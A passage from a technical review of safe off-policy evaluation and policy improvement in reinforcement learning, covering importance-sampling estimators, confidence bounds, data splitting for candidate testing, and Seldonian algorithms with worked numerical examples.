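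Truncation also can't make up for missing matches. In the ten-step example, suppose the new policy always earns a return of 1. Showing that J is at least 0.5 with 95 percent confidence would take about 60,000 trajectories from the old policy, even with the best choice of c and an average sample. With Hoeffding's inequality, six trajectories from the new policy would be enough.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

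The alternatives give up some certainty for a narrower margin. In their work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues offer two of them alongside the truncated inequality. Student's t-test uses the bound

$$\bar X-\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1},$$

where the last factor is a percentile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for large samples at δ = 0.05. With 800 trajectories and a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 0.06. The truncated inequality with c = 10 gives 0.11 from the term in c and 0.10 from the variance term, or about 0.20 in total, even if truncation costs nothing. Matching the t-test's margin would take it about 4,700 trajectories.

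By the central limit theorem, the t-test's normality assumption becomes nearly true as n grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be for a given problem. With weighted returns, the approximation often errs on the cautious side. The sample usually misses the rare huge values, so its average is too low, and when one does appear, it also inflates the standard deviation.

Rare disasters cause the opposite error. Suppose a new policy is close enough to the old one that the weights are all about 1, and its return is 1 in 99 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, so J is 0.99. A sample of 50 trajectories contains no failures 60 percent of the time. The standard deviation is then zero, and the t-test returns a lower bound of 1, which is higher than J. The test's error rate is therefore 60 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. On the same sample, the inequality with c = 1 gives a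 valid lower bound of 0.82.

The bootstrap uses the data themselves in place of the normal curve. It draws n values at random, with replacement, from the n weighted returns and records their mean. Thomas and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times and sort the means. The simplest bootstrap would use the value with 5 percent of the means below it as the lower bound. They use the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version, which adjusts that cut-off based on how many resampled means fall below the original mean and on skewness, measured by leaving out one observation at a time.

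BCa assumes that the sample resembles the full distribution. In the example with rare failures, it would fail as the t-test does, because resampling 50 identical values always gives the same mean. Both methods are therefore semi-safe. Thomas and colleagues defend them by noting that medical researchers routinely use BCa. They also argue that with many trajectories, the normality assumption may matter less than the assumption that the environment is an unchanging Markov decision process. That is reasonable when no trajectory dominates the average, but a user has to check for this with each new policy because the weights change with the policy.

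They measured the error rates by drawing samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computing 95 percent lower bounds on its known mean. They ran 100,000 trials, with sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The truncated inequality never produced a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate began well under 5 percent and rose towards it as the sample size grew, while BCa's stayed around 5 percent throughout. When Thomas repeated the test with a million trials for his dissertation, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5 percent.

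The inequality's perfect record means it wastes data, as Hoeffding's did in the click example. The test is less reassuring about the other two methods, because good results on this gamma distribution are weak evidence about more skewed ones. Thomas and colleagues chose it to resemble weighted returns, but its skewness is only 1.4, compared with about 32 for the weights in the ten-step example.

### Estimators with less variance

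A better estimator can narrow the margin before any inequality comes into play. Per-decision importance sampling starts from the fact that a reward at step t can't depend on later actions. It therefore weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k\Big)r_t,\qquad \rho_k=\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k|s_k)} .$$

In the ten-step example, the weight on the first reward is at most 2 instead of 1,024. The estimate remains unbiased, but the method doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, such as whether a patient survives treatment. Negative rewards are also a problem, because a large weight can push the estimate far below zero and the truncated inequality requires values that aren't negative. Thomas uses a normalised version to avoid this. On a digital marketing problem, it gave a lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's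 click rate from 100,000 trajectories, compared with an observed rate of 0.00432 for the old policy.

Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This gives a weighted average of the observed returns, so the estimate can never exceed the largest of them. In the ten-step example, it is the average return of the matching trajectories. The estimate is biased, because with a single trajectory the weight cancels and leaves the return the old policy got. This bias disappears as data accumulate. But dividing every term by the same total means the terms are no longer independent, so the truncated inequality no longer applies. Thomas recommends combining a weighted per-decision estimator with BCa when an approximate bound is acceptable.

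He warns that if the new policy is worse than the best behaviour policy, this combination may produce a lower bound on the behaviour policy's performance instead. This does little harm when the threshold is the baseline's exact performance, since a valid lower bound on that number will rarely exceed it. But if the user allows a tolerance ζ, a terrible new policy could pass because the baseline itself exceeds J(π_b) − ζ.

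A third approach brings in a model. One could fit a model of the environment to the data and compute the new policy's value inside it. This keeps the variance low, but nobody can tell from the data how wrong the model is. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use the model for a first guess and importance weights to correct it. Working backwards from the last step, with D_{H+1} = 0, they compute

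$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where Q̂ is the model's prediction for each action and V̂ averages those predictions over the new policy's choices. The estimate for the trajectory is D_1.

On the one-visit website, suppose the model correctly predicts a click rate of 0.10 for the finance offer but predicts 0.15 for the discount, whose true rate is 0.20. The model's estimate for the new policy is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. Thirty percent of the recorded visits showed the discount, each with weight 2, and their click rate was 0.05 above the prediction on average. The correction is therefore 0.3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.03, and adding it to the estimate gives the correct value of 0.16.

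The correction adds no bias for any model fitted on separate data, because the average of ρQ̂ under the old policy is exactly V̂ and the two cancel. A bad model can still add variance. The name "doubly robust" comes from problems where the old policy's probabilities are also unknown and the estimate is still right in the long run if either the model or the estimated probabilities are right.

How much this helps depends on where the randomness comes from. If the environment in the ten-step example is deterministic and the model is exact, every correction is zero and each trajectory gives the true J. If instead the only reward is a final click that occurs with probability ½, even a perfect model leaves a variance of 256 per trajectory, compared with 512 for plain importance sampling. With 1,000 trajectories, a variance of 256 gives a standard error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jiang and Li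 prove that no unbiased estimator can do better unless it assumes that different histories can lead to the same state.

The gain from using a model can be small even in one-step problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest variance attainable in these problems with large samples. For the website, that minimum is 0.213 per visit, compared with 0.237 for plain weighting. Most of the noise comes from the clicks themselves, so no model can remove it.

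Jiang and Li tested their doubly robust estimator on a 100-step Mountain Car task. The old policy chose among three actions at random, and the new policies mixed a learned policy with 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the random one. Each evaluation used 5,000 trajectories, and errors were averaged over more than 4,000 runs. With the best split of the data between fitting a model and correcting it, the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors for all four mixtures than ordinary or weighted importance sampling using all the data. On a simulated sailing task, weighted importance sampling matched it for two of the four mixtures.

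Jiang and Li then used the estimators to decide whether to replace the random policy. Using the doubly robust estimator, they accepted good policies that differed more from the old one, which improved performance much more. To check that this estimator didn't also lead them to accept bad policies too readily, they repeated the test with candidates trained to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 trajectories and equally strict settings, it was at least as safe as importance sampling. The bound in these tests was the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, so the result supports a semi-safe method. They chose this bound because strict intervals are, in their words, "usually too pessimistic".

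### Weighting states instead of trajectories

The ten-step example is easier if every step happens in the same state. A thousand trajectories then contain 10,000 decisions, about 5,000 of which use the new policy's action. The average reward after those 5,000 decisions gives an accurate estimate of J, even though hardly any trajectory matches the new policy at every step. Importance sampling does not exploit the shared state because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

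Estimators based on state-visitation ratios use weights of the form

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_D}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\,r(s,a)\right].$$

Here d_D(s, a) is the share of recorded decisions in which action a was taken in state s, and d_π(s, a) is the corresponding discounted share under the new policy. In the one-state example, the ratio is 2 for the first action and 0 for the other, however long the task lasts.

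d_π depends on the unknown transition function, so the ratio must be estimated from the data, whereas importance weights can be computed directly from the two policies. The data constrain the ratio because the new policy's visits to any state must equal its starts there plus its discounted arrivals. A table of ratios can satisfy these equations when there are few states, but with many states someone must choose a family of functions and hope it contains a good approximation.

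The state must also include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose users lose interest after seeing the discount three times, but the website's state doesn't record how often they have seen it. An estimator that works state by state will average users who are still interested with those who aren't, and may overrate a policy that always shows the discount. Importance sampling over whole trajectories avoids this error because it counts only histories the new policy could have produced.

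Jiang and Xie analyse a related method that estimates the new policy's values directly. Let f be any estimate of Q_π, and let its Bellman error at (s, a) be f(s, a) minus the immediate reward plus the discounted value of f at the next state. The error in J is exactly the average Bellman error over the states and actions the new policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. The data control this error only over recorded states and actions. But if no state-action pair is more than C_π times as common under the new policy as in the data, the average squared error can grow by at most that factor. The result is

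$$|\hat J-J|\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where V_max is the largest possible return, n now counts single transitions and |𝓕| is the number of functions under consideration. C_π, which is 2 in the one-state example, takes the place of the exponential factor.

This bound shows how the error shrinks with more data, but it can't serve as a safety test as it stands, because ≲ omits a constant and C_π is unknown. The result also requires Bellman completeness, meaning that if f is in the family, then so is the function that gives the immediate reward plus the discounted next value of f. Enlarging the family can break this condition, because the family must also contain the corresponding function for each one added. Without completeness, a standard fitting method can diverge even with unlimited data and a family that contains the correct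 answer. In that case, δ accounts only for sampling error and leaves out the error from the family.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, reporting that intervals valid for finite samples exist under mild regularity conditions. Jiang and Xie say the nature of Bellman completeness is still under debate. For a neural network, a user who wants a guarantee at δ = 0.05 has no obvious way to establish it from the data.

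*Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more specific assumption that the value is a sum of separate functions of the state variables and that only a few of them matter. In return, longer trajectories can raise the confidence level as well as reduce the error. A comparable 2021 result needed more independent trajectories to raise the confidence level, which is a problem when a study follows only a few patients, each for years. However, the failure probability in the new theorem contains an unspecified constant, so a user can't set that probability to 5 percent.

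### Sharper bounds since 2025

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, keep importance weights and improve the inequality. Their lower bound comes from an imaginary gambler who tries to disprove the claim that J equals some number ν. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before seeing each weighted return X_i, stakes a fraction b of it. The stake is multiplied by X_i/ν and the rest stays as cash, so after n trajectories the gambler has

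$$W_n(\nu)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-b+b\,\frac{X_i}{\nu}\Big).$$

If J equals ν, each factor averages 1 and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For δ = 0.05, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If J is higher than ν, a sensible gambler's money tends to grow. The lower confidence bound is the smallest ν at which the gambler has no more than 1/δ.

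This works for any independent, non-negative observations with the same mean, and it needs no upper limit or threshold c. It still requires a choice of b, which Ryu and colleagues avoid by spreading the starting money over all possible fractions. This reduces final wealth by a modest factor, about 50 for 800 trajectories, which adds only a logarithmic term to the margin. In the earlier comparison with a standard deviation of 1, a second-order approximation puts the margin near 0.13, between the t-test's 0.06 and the truncated inequality's 0.20. Their general theorem gives a much weaker guarantee, a gap of at most about 0.77 with 90 percent probability, but that only limits how loose the bound can be and doesn't affect its validity.

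Ryu and colleagues claim that their bound gives the tightest available guarantee for evaluating a policy and for choosing among a finite set. The gap shrinks as the standard deviation of the weighted rewards falls. In logarithmic smoothing, a 2024 method that damps large weights, the gap depends on the average square of the weighted rewards, which is larger, and the user has to tune a parameter. In experiments on three data sets, they chose among 48 policies using their bound, logarithmic smoothing and the original empirical Bernstein inequality. Their bound came first or was statistically tied for first at every sample size. All the tests were one-step problems. The mathematics also applies to whole trajectories, but the weights are far more extreme there.

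In the ten-step example, the betting bound would need about 47,000 trajectories instead of 60,000 to show that J is at least 0.5. Saving a fifth of the data is worthwhile, but the old policy still produces a matching trajectory only once in 1,024 tries.

All these bounds concern the new policy alone, but the baseline's performance is often uncertain too. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) switch to a new search-ranking policy only when its lower bound is at least as high as an upper bound for the policy in use. Each bound may fail with probability up to δ, so the chance of a bad switch at any given time is at most 2δ. Their algorithm also tests each policy on data that helped to train it, which the bounds don't allow for. Truncation can't supply the upper bound, because it only lowers the estimate. Jagerman and colleagues can use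 the untruncated inequality because their problem has only one step, so the largest possible value is the largest reward divided by the smallest probability in the records.

If the baseline produced the data, it is simpler to estimate the improvement directly. The average of w(τ)R(τ) − R(τ) is J(π) − J(π_b), so a single lower bound above zero is enough. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) bounds the improvement directly for language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring system picks one. For several values of N, the method computes lower bounds on the improvement over a single answer, and these bounds all hold together. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is positive. Its "no-harm guarantee" holds only in the limit of unlimited data, so the method is semi-safe with any real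 sample.

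## How is one candidate policy chosen and tested?

The lower bounds described so far assume that someone fixed the new policy before looking at the data. Searching for a better policy violates this assumption because the search picks the policy that looks best on the data. In their 2015 work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues address this by using one part of the data to find a single candidate policy and the rest to test it.

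### Why the search and the test need separate data

Suppose a company uses all its records to test two new policies, both slightly worse than the baseline, and adopts one if it passes. Each test wrongly passes its policy up to 5 percent of the time. If the two mistakes never happen on the same data set, the company adopts a bad policy up to 10 percent of the time, although it meant to allow only 5 percent. A real search compares far more policies, and with 20 bad ones and independent mistakes, at least one passes up to 64 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

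Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and four fifths in a test set. By the time the test begins, the candidate policy π_c is fixed, and the test trajectories had no influence on it. For every possible search set, therefore,

$$\Pr\big(\pi_c\ \text{passes and}\ J(\pi_c)<\text{threshold}\ \big|\ D_{\text{search}}\big)\le\delta ,$$

and averaging over search sets leaves the limit at δ. It makes no difference how many policies the search compared or how poor its method was. But the algorithm gets only one attempt. If the candidate fails, the answer is No Solution Found, because trying the runner-up on the same test data would bring the problem back.

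The alternative to splitting the data is to test every policy on all of it and divide δ by the number of policies. With 100 policies, each test is allowed an error probability of 0.05 percent, which makes Hoeffding's margin 1.6 times as wide. Setting aside a fifth of the data for the search widens the margin by 12 percent, about as much as correcting for two policies. The split limits the search more than the test, because only a fifth of the trajectories can be used to find a good candidate.

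### Searching for a policy that will pass

The batch algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the trajectories into a search set and a test set.
2. Use the search set to find one candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set alone.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the threshold, and otherwise return No Solution Found.

Any learning method could supply the candidate, but a policy with a high estimated return is no use if it fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore predict the test result during the search. They calculate the predicted bound from the average and spread of a policy's weighted returns on the search set, using the size of the test set in the formula.

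Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories, 200 for the search and 800 for the test, the threshold is 0.40 and the test is a t-test. Policy A has an estimated return of 0.80, but its weighted returns have a standard deviation of 8. Policy B has an estimated return of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 1. With 800 test trajectories, the margins are about 0.47 for A and 0.06 for B, so the predicted bounds are 0.33 and 0.44. The search picks B. If the search had calculated the bounds using 200 trajectories instead of 800, B's bound would have been 0.38, and the search would have ruled out both policies.

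The search picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those predicted to pass the test. It estimates returns with weighted importance sampling, which has lower variance. If no policy is predicted to pass, the search submits the one with the highest predicted bound. A wrong prediction can lead to testing a policy that fails, but it can't weaken the guarantee, because the test doesn't use the predictions.

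### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on the search set but fails on the test set. In the earlier ten-step example, the old policy chose between two actions at random. Suppose the search set has ten trajectories, one of which earned a return of 1, and the test set has 40. A policy that copies all ten of that trajectory's actions gives it a weight of 1,024. If none of the other search trajectories match, the predicted t-test bound is about 16, although no return can exceed 1. There is a 96 percent chance that no test trajectory matches either, in which case the policy fails.

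To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues limit the search to mixtures that follow a new policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise. With α = 0.1, the copying policy chooses each recorded action with probability 0.55 instead of 1, and the weight of the lucky trajectory falls from 1,024 to 2.6. A small α also excludes good policies that differ a lot from the baseline. For example, if the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4, α = 0.5 keeps the mixture's probability of taking it between 0.2 and 0.7.

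The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the search set. It divides the set into up to 20 parts, finds the best mixture for a given α using all parts but one, and scores that mixture on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and averages the scores. It then searches again on the whole search set, using the α with the best average. Conservative policy iteration mixes policies in the same way, but Kakade and Langford derived its α from a worst-case bound to make the step safe, while here α only affects how likely the candidate is to pass and how good it can be.

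A mixture holds the new policy back equally in every state, even where the evidence is strong. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective method for one-step problems with two treatments. The method uses half the data to find the policy with the best estimated return and others that are nearly as good. For each of these, it builds a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best one, then chooses among the versions using the other half of the data. In safe policy improvement, the baseline can handle the cases where the new policy abstains.

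### The gridworld, Mountain Car and marketing experiments

Thomas and colleagues ran the batch algorithm on Mountain Car 100 times at each of four sample sizes: 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. With the truncated inequality, the only fully safe choice of bound, the algorithm could improve the policy with 900 trajectories. They tested no sizes between 200 and 900, so the minimum could be lower. They report that adding cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400, but they don't show the results. The t-test needed fewer trajectories than the inequality, and the BCa bootstrap needed the fewest.

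A repeated version, which collects new data after each round, was also tested on Mountain Car, a four-by-four gridworld and a marketing simulator. In the gridworld, every move loses one point and a run lasts at most ten moves. The handmade starting policy was decent but left room for improvement. The marketing simulator describes each user by 31 numbers, and the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement over 20 visits. Cross-validation helped early on in all three problems, when data were scarce. After the algorithm's first improvement, the extra computation cross-validation required brought little benefit.

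The repeated version never accepted a policy below the threshold in the gridworld or the marketing simulator. On Mountain Car, its error rate stayed below 0.6 percent for every bound, with or without cross-validation, when up to 5 percent was allowed. These rates are encouraging, particularly because this version reuses old test data, which the theory doesn't allow. But the marketing result comes from ten runs per method, and seeing no errors in ten runs is compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent. The starting policies also left a lot of room for improvement, so the algorithm may rarely have had to test a candidate just below the threshold.

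Thomas and colleagues say that BCa could guarantee improvement with as few as 50 trajectories, and Theocharous and colleagues repeat the claim for the marketing simulator. When the simulator shows advertisements at random, about 0.38 percent of visits bring a click, so 50 users produce about four clicks. A bootstrap can't estimate a distribution well from four clicks, so a 95 percent guarantee based on them deserves little trust.

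### What an acceptance does not mean

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, 900 of them bad, 36 percent of the accepted policies were bad even though every test kept its promise. If 990 are bad, and bad ones still pass 5 percent of the time and good ones 80 percent, about 50 bad policies and eight good ones pass, and the share rises to 86 percent. If b is the share of candidates that are bad and p is the chance that a good one passes, the share of accepted policies that are bad is

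$$\frac{b\,\delta}{b\,\delta+(1-b)\,p}.$$

The table gives this share for p = 0.8.

| Bad candidates | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 36% | 10% | 1% |
| 99% | 86% | 55% | 11% |

A smaller δ helps a great deal and requires fairly little extra data. With Hoeffding's inequality, lowering δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes 2.3 times as many trajectories for the same margin.

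The same problem occurs in A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) cites a 2022 finding by Berman and Van den Bulte that up to 25 percent of apparent effects were false when companies tested at the 5 percent level without correcting for the number of tests. In the paper's own simulations, where 80 percent of changes had no effect, up to half of the discoveries were false. The table gives 20 percent for that case, but the formula would give 50 percent if real improvements passed only 20 percent of the time. A weaker test therefore raises the share of false discoveries even when δ stays the same.

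The 86 percent figure is pessimistic because only policies just below the threshold pass close to 5 percent of the time. In the one-visit website example, with a baseline click rate of 0.10 and a t-test on 1,000 visits, a rule with a true rate just under 0.10 passes about 4 percent of the time. A rule with a true rate of 0.08 passes less than once in 10,000 tries. If most accepted policies are bad, most of the bad ones are probably only slightly worse than the baseline.

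A user who runs many tests can also check what share of candidates pass. In the example with 990 bad policies, fewer than 6 percent of all candidates pass. Mistakes alone could account for 5 percent, so a pass rate this low is a sign that most acceptances may be errors.

### Testing several candidates on the same data

Some later methods test a group of candidates instead of one. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) does so because trajectories from a single policy give precise estimates only for policies that resemble it, so a test on them mostly confirms small variations on the policy already in use. The method deploys every policy that passes and divides the next batch of trajectories equally among them.

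They kept the one-fifth and four-fifths split but used a t-test, so the method is semi-safe at best. To allow for several candidates, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of bad policies among those accepted (the false discovery rate). This deals directly with the base-rate problem, but it doesn't limit the chance of accepting at least one bad policy. Suppose five of ten candidates are clearly good, the other five are just below the threshold, and the tests are independent. At the 5 percent level, the false discovery rate is 2.5 percent, but the chance that at least one bad policy passes is about 14 percent. All the policies that pass go into use, so some users would then get a bad one.

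The threshold is also lenient, because Cohen and colleagues set it to a lower confidence bound on the performance of the policies used so far rather than to their average return. If a single candidate has the same margin as those policies, the two margins cancel, and it passes whenever its estimated return is at least as high as their average. A candidate as good as the old policies would then pass about half the time, and a slightly worse one nearly as often. The lower threshold in effect allows a tolerance ζ that shrinks as data accumulate.

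In a gridworld with an added diagonal move, the method learned faster than a version that tested and used one policy at a time. Each round collected 40 trajectories. Over 50 runs, the method's final return averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the single-policy version. The method confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average and succeeded in every run, while the single-policy version took 22 rounds and failed in five runs. Error rates were well below 5 percent.

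*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) keeps its bound fully valid when comparing several candidate policies for coordinating AI agents by training and fixing all the candidates before collecting new validation trajectories from the policy in use. It applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to two estimates of each candidate's improvement and takes the larger lower bound. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses the data to choose among its candidates, so its bounds must all hold simultaneously. It must also account for the dependence between these bounds, which all come from the same data.

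*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) argues that data splitting and corrections for many tests work badly when effects are small, data are noisy and there are many candidates. Under these conditions, a policy that looks good on the search set often fails on the test set, and correcting for every candidate makes all the bounds too wide. The paper's method uses the entire data set both to select policies and to test them. It adds noise to the selection so that no single record can greatly influence which policies are selected, then adjusts the confidence bounds for the influence that remains.

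Cho and colleagues report finding acceptable policies up to 300 percent more often than with standard methods, using data from a company that wanted to send text messages to the right customers. That figure is a best case for a one-step problem. The better-performing of the method's two versions is semi-safe because its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

### Uses in marketing, language models and driving

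Theocharous and colleagues tried a similar procedure on records from two banks' websites. The larger data set covered 4 million visits and 12 offers. On a first visit, the site assigned each user either to a targeted policy or to one that chose offers at random, and about 250,000 visits came from the random policy. The researchers trained new policies on the targeted data and used part of the random data to select the one with the highest lower bound. Once they had chosen a policy, they computed a final bound on random data they had held back.

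They presented the result as a "risk plot", which shows the lower bound at every confidence level. The plot is informative, but a manager who picks a confidence level after seeing it loses the guarantee at that level. The actual failure probability is the largest one the manager would have been willing to accept.

Theocharous and colleagues say that Adobe, the software company where Theocharous worked, had been implementing recommendation systems of this general kind. Their results for the safety-tested algorithm come from the marketing simulator, and their results for the banks come from past records. Neither set of results shows what happened when real customers saw offers from a policy that had passed the test.

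*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same two stages, candidate selection and a safety test, to language models. The test computes an upper bound on a measure of unsafe behaviour instead of a lower bound on reward. The test is semi-safe because it uses a t-test, but the paper also offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* keeps the held-out test, but its bound is not fully valid. In each round, a simulated car makes 39 trips under its current policy. The method trains a candidate on 13 of them and adds the other 26 to the test set. It replaces the current policy if the candidate's BCa lower bound at 90 percent confidence is higher than the current policy's estimated return. If the candidate fails, the method tests the next one on the same trips plus 26 new ones. Each new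 attempt is another chance for a bad candidate to pass, and the method doesn't correct for this. The test set also starts out very small. If the current policy crashes on one trip in 20, there is a 26 percent chance that the first 26 test trips include no crash.

The candidates come from PPO, a standard learning method, so comparing the planner with ordinary PPO gives some idea of what the test adds. In simulation, the planner's final return was 44.7 percent higher than PPO's when a truck cut in suddenly, 108.2 percent higher when the car ahead braked hard and 64.4 percent higher in congested motorway traffic. Confidence levels of 70 and 80 percent, also tested in simulation, led to more policy changes and less steady improvement.

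The return in these tests is the sum of rewards for speed, comfort, keeping a distance and avoiding collisions, and the test covers only this total. Driving at the speed limit adds 1.5 points per step and a collision subtracts 20, so about 13 steps at that speed offset a collision. Early in training, the scores for comfort and distance fell while the car learned to drive faster.

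## How can limits on harm be guaranteed separately from reward?

The driving planner's safety test checked only total reward, so a candidate could have passed by driving faster even if it collided more often. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) prevent this by letting the user define harm separately from reward and limit the chance that an algorithm returns a harmful solution. They call algorithms that respect such limits Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

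### The Seldonian problem

Machine learning usually means searching for the solution that maximises some objective. In the Seldonian framework, the designer searches for an algorithm instead:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A} f(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n .$$

Here a is a learning algorithm, D is the data it receives, and a(D) is the solution it returns. The function f measures how useful the algorithm is, for example by the expected return of the policies it produces. Each g_i measures one kind of harm and is positive when a solution causes too much of it. For example, if a hospital will accept bad reactions in at most 1 percent of patients, g_i is the true rate of bad reactions under a treatment rule minus 0.01.

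As in the guarantee for return, only the data are random, so the constraint applies to the algorithm rather than to a single solution. The designer has to prove that the constraint holds for any distribution the data may come from. The user can then choose g and δ without further analysis. Finding the best algorithm is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues count an algorithm as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to do well on f, even if it isn't the best. Returning No Solution Found counts as harmless, which makes sense only if an acceptable system is already in place.

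The user doesn't need to know how harmful any particular solution is, only how to recognise harm in a record. For policies, the user supplies a score r′ for each trajectory, such as −1 if a bad reaction occurred and 0 otherwise. The harm measure is then

$$g(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[r'(\tau)\,\big|\,\pi_b\big]-\mathbb E\big[r'(\tau)\,\big|\,\pi\big],$$

which is positive when the new policy π causes more bad reactions than the baseline π_b. Importance weights can estimate the second term from old trajectories, just as they estimate return.

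If r′ is the return itself, g becomes J(π_b) − J(π), and the constraint becomes the guarantee of policy improvement with zero tolerance. This is the special case in which harm means lower return. Thomas and colleagues place the 2015 work on policy improvement in this category, along with baseline bootstrapping. In the driving example, a user could keep the same reward and add a constraint with r′ = −1 for every trip that ends in a collision, so that extra speed could no longer make up for extra collisions.

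Their algorithms keep the candidate search and held-out safety test from 2015, but the test computes an upper bound on each harm. With five constraints at δ = 5 percent each, the definition alone would allow an algorithm to violate at least one of them up to 25 percent of the time. The safety test keeps the overall limit at 5 percent. A candidate must pass a test for each constraint, so one that violates a constraint can get through only if that constraint's test errs. The drawback is that a harmless candidate must also pass all five tests, which makes it more likely to be rejected.

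### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty, the estimated harm times a weight λ, from the objective. Choosing λ is hard because it sets the trade-off between two quantities the user doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with an algorithm that predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumé scores. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The résumé score is aptitude plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

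The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the résumé score. On average, it is a third of a point too low for group A and a third of a point too high for group B, a gap of 0.67. The gap arises because the objective is accuracy. It persists with unlimited data, even though the two groups are the same size and the records are unbiased. Eliminating it would raise the mean squared error from 0.67 to 1.

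Suppose the user wants a gap of at most 0.1. With unlimited data, minimising the squared error plus λ times the gap leaves a gap of (2 − 2λ)/3, so λ has to be at least 0.85. (Thomas and colleagues report about 4.9 from a simulation, which their printed formula doesn't reproduce.) If the noise in the résumé scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the gap would be (4 − λ)/3. A λ of 0.85 would then leave a gap of 1.05, and λ would have to be at least 3.7 to meet the limit. A Seldonian algorithm lets the user specify the limit of 0.1 directly, in units of aptitude.

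Even a well-chosen λ can't protect against unlucky data, because the penalty applies to estimated harm. Suppose a new insulin rule causes dangerously low blood sugar on 2 percent of days, compared with 1 percent under the current rule. A 30-day record of the new rule has a 55 percent chance of containing no such day. If it contains none, the estimated harm and the penalty are both zero, however large λ is. Searching through many rules makes this problem worse, as it does for estimated returns. For the same record with no dangerous days, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 22 percent on the share of dangerous days, so a safety test would return No Solution Found.

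Penalties can still help in the search for a candidate. One algorithm in the student experiments below uses a penalty in its search and then applies the ordinary safety test. A poor choice of λ can make the algorithm's predictions less accurate or lead to No Solution Found, but can't weaken the guarantee.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues first tested the framework on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. They defined a predictor as harmful if its average error for men differed from its average error for women by more than 0.05 grade points. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the gap within the limit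 with approximately 95 percent probability.

The probability is approximate because both versions use Student's t-test. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms quasi-Seldonian, or semi-safe. They also describe a fully Seldonian version based on Hoeffding's inequality, but even this large data set would probably have been too small for it. The test pairs men with women and averages the differences between their errors. If grades and predictions lie between 0 and 4, each difference lies between −8 and 8. Holding back four fifths of the students for the test gives at most about 17,300 pairs. Hoeffding's margin is then 0.165, over three times the permitted gap.

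If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the t-test's margin is only 0.015. Its assumption of normality is also reasonable here, because the average of thousands of differences within a fixed range is very close to normal. Both margins use a failure probability of 2.5 percent because the algorithm splits δ between a gap in favour of men and one in favour of women. This split is stricter than necessary, since the true gap can't exceed the limit in both directions at once, and so only one of the two tests can wrongly pass a harmful candidate.

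The second experiment used the same students, but the task was to predict whether each one's average grade would be above 3.0. Here the user could type in a formula for the harm, and the experiment covered five common definitions of fairness.

| Definition | What should be similar for men and women |
|---|---|
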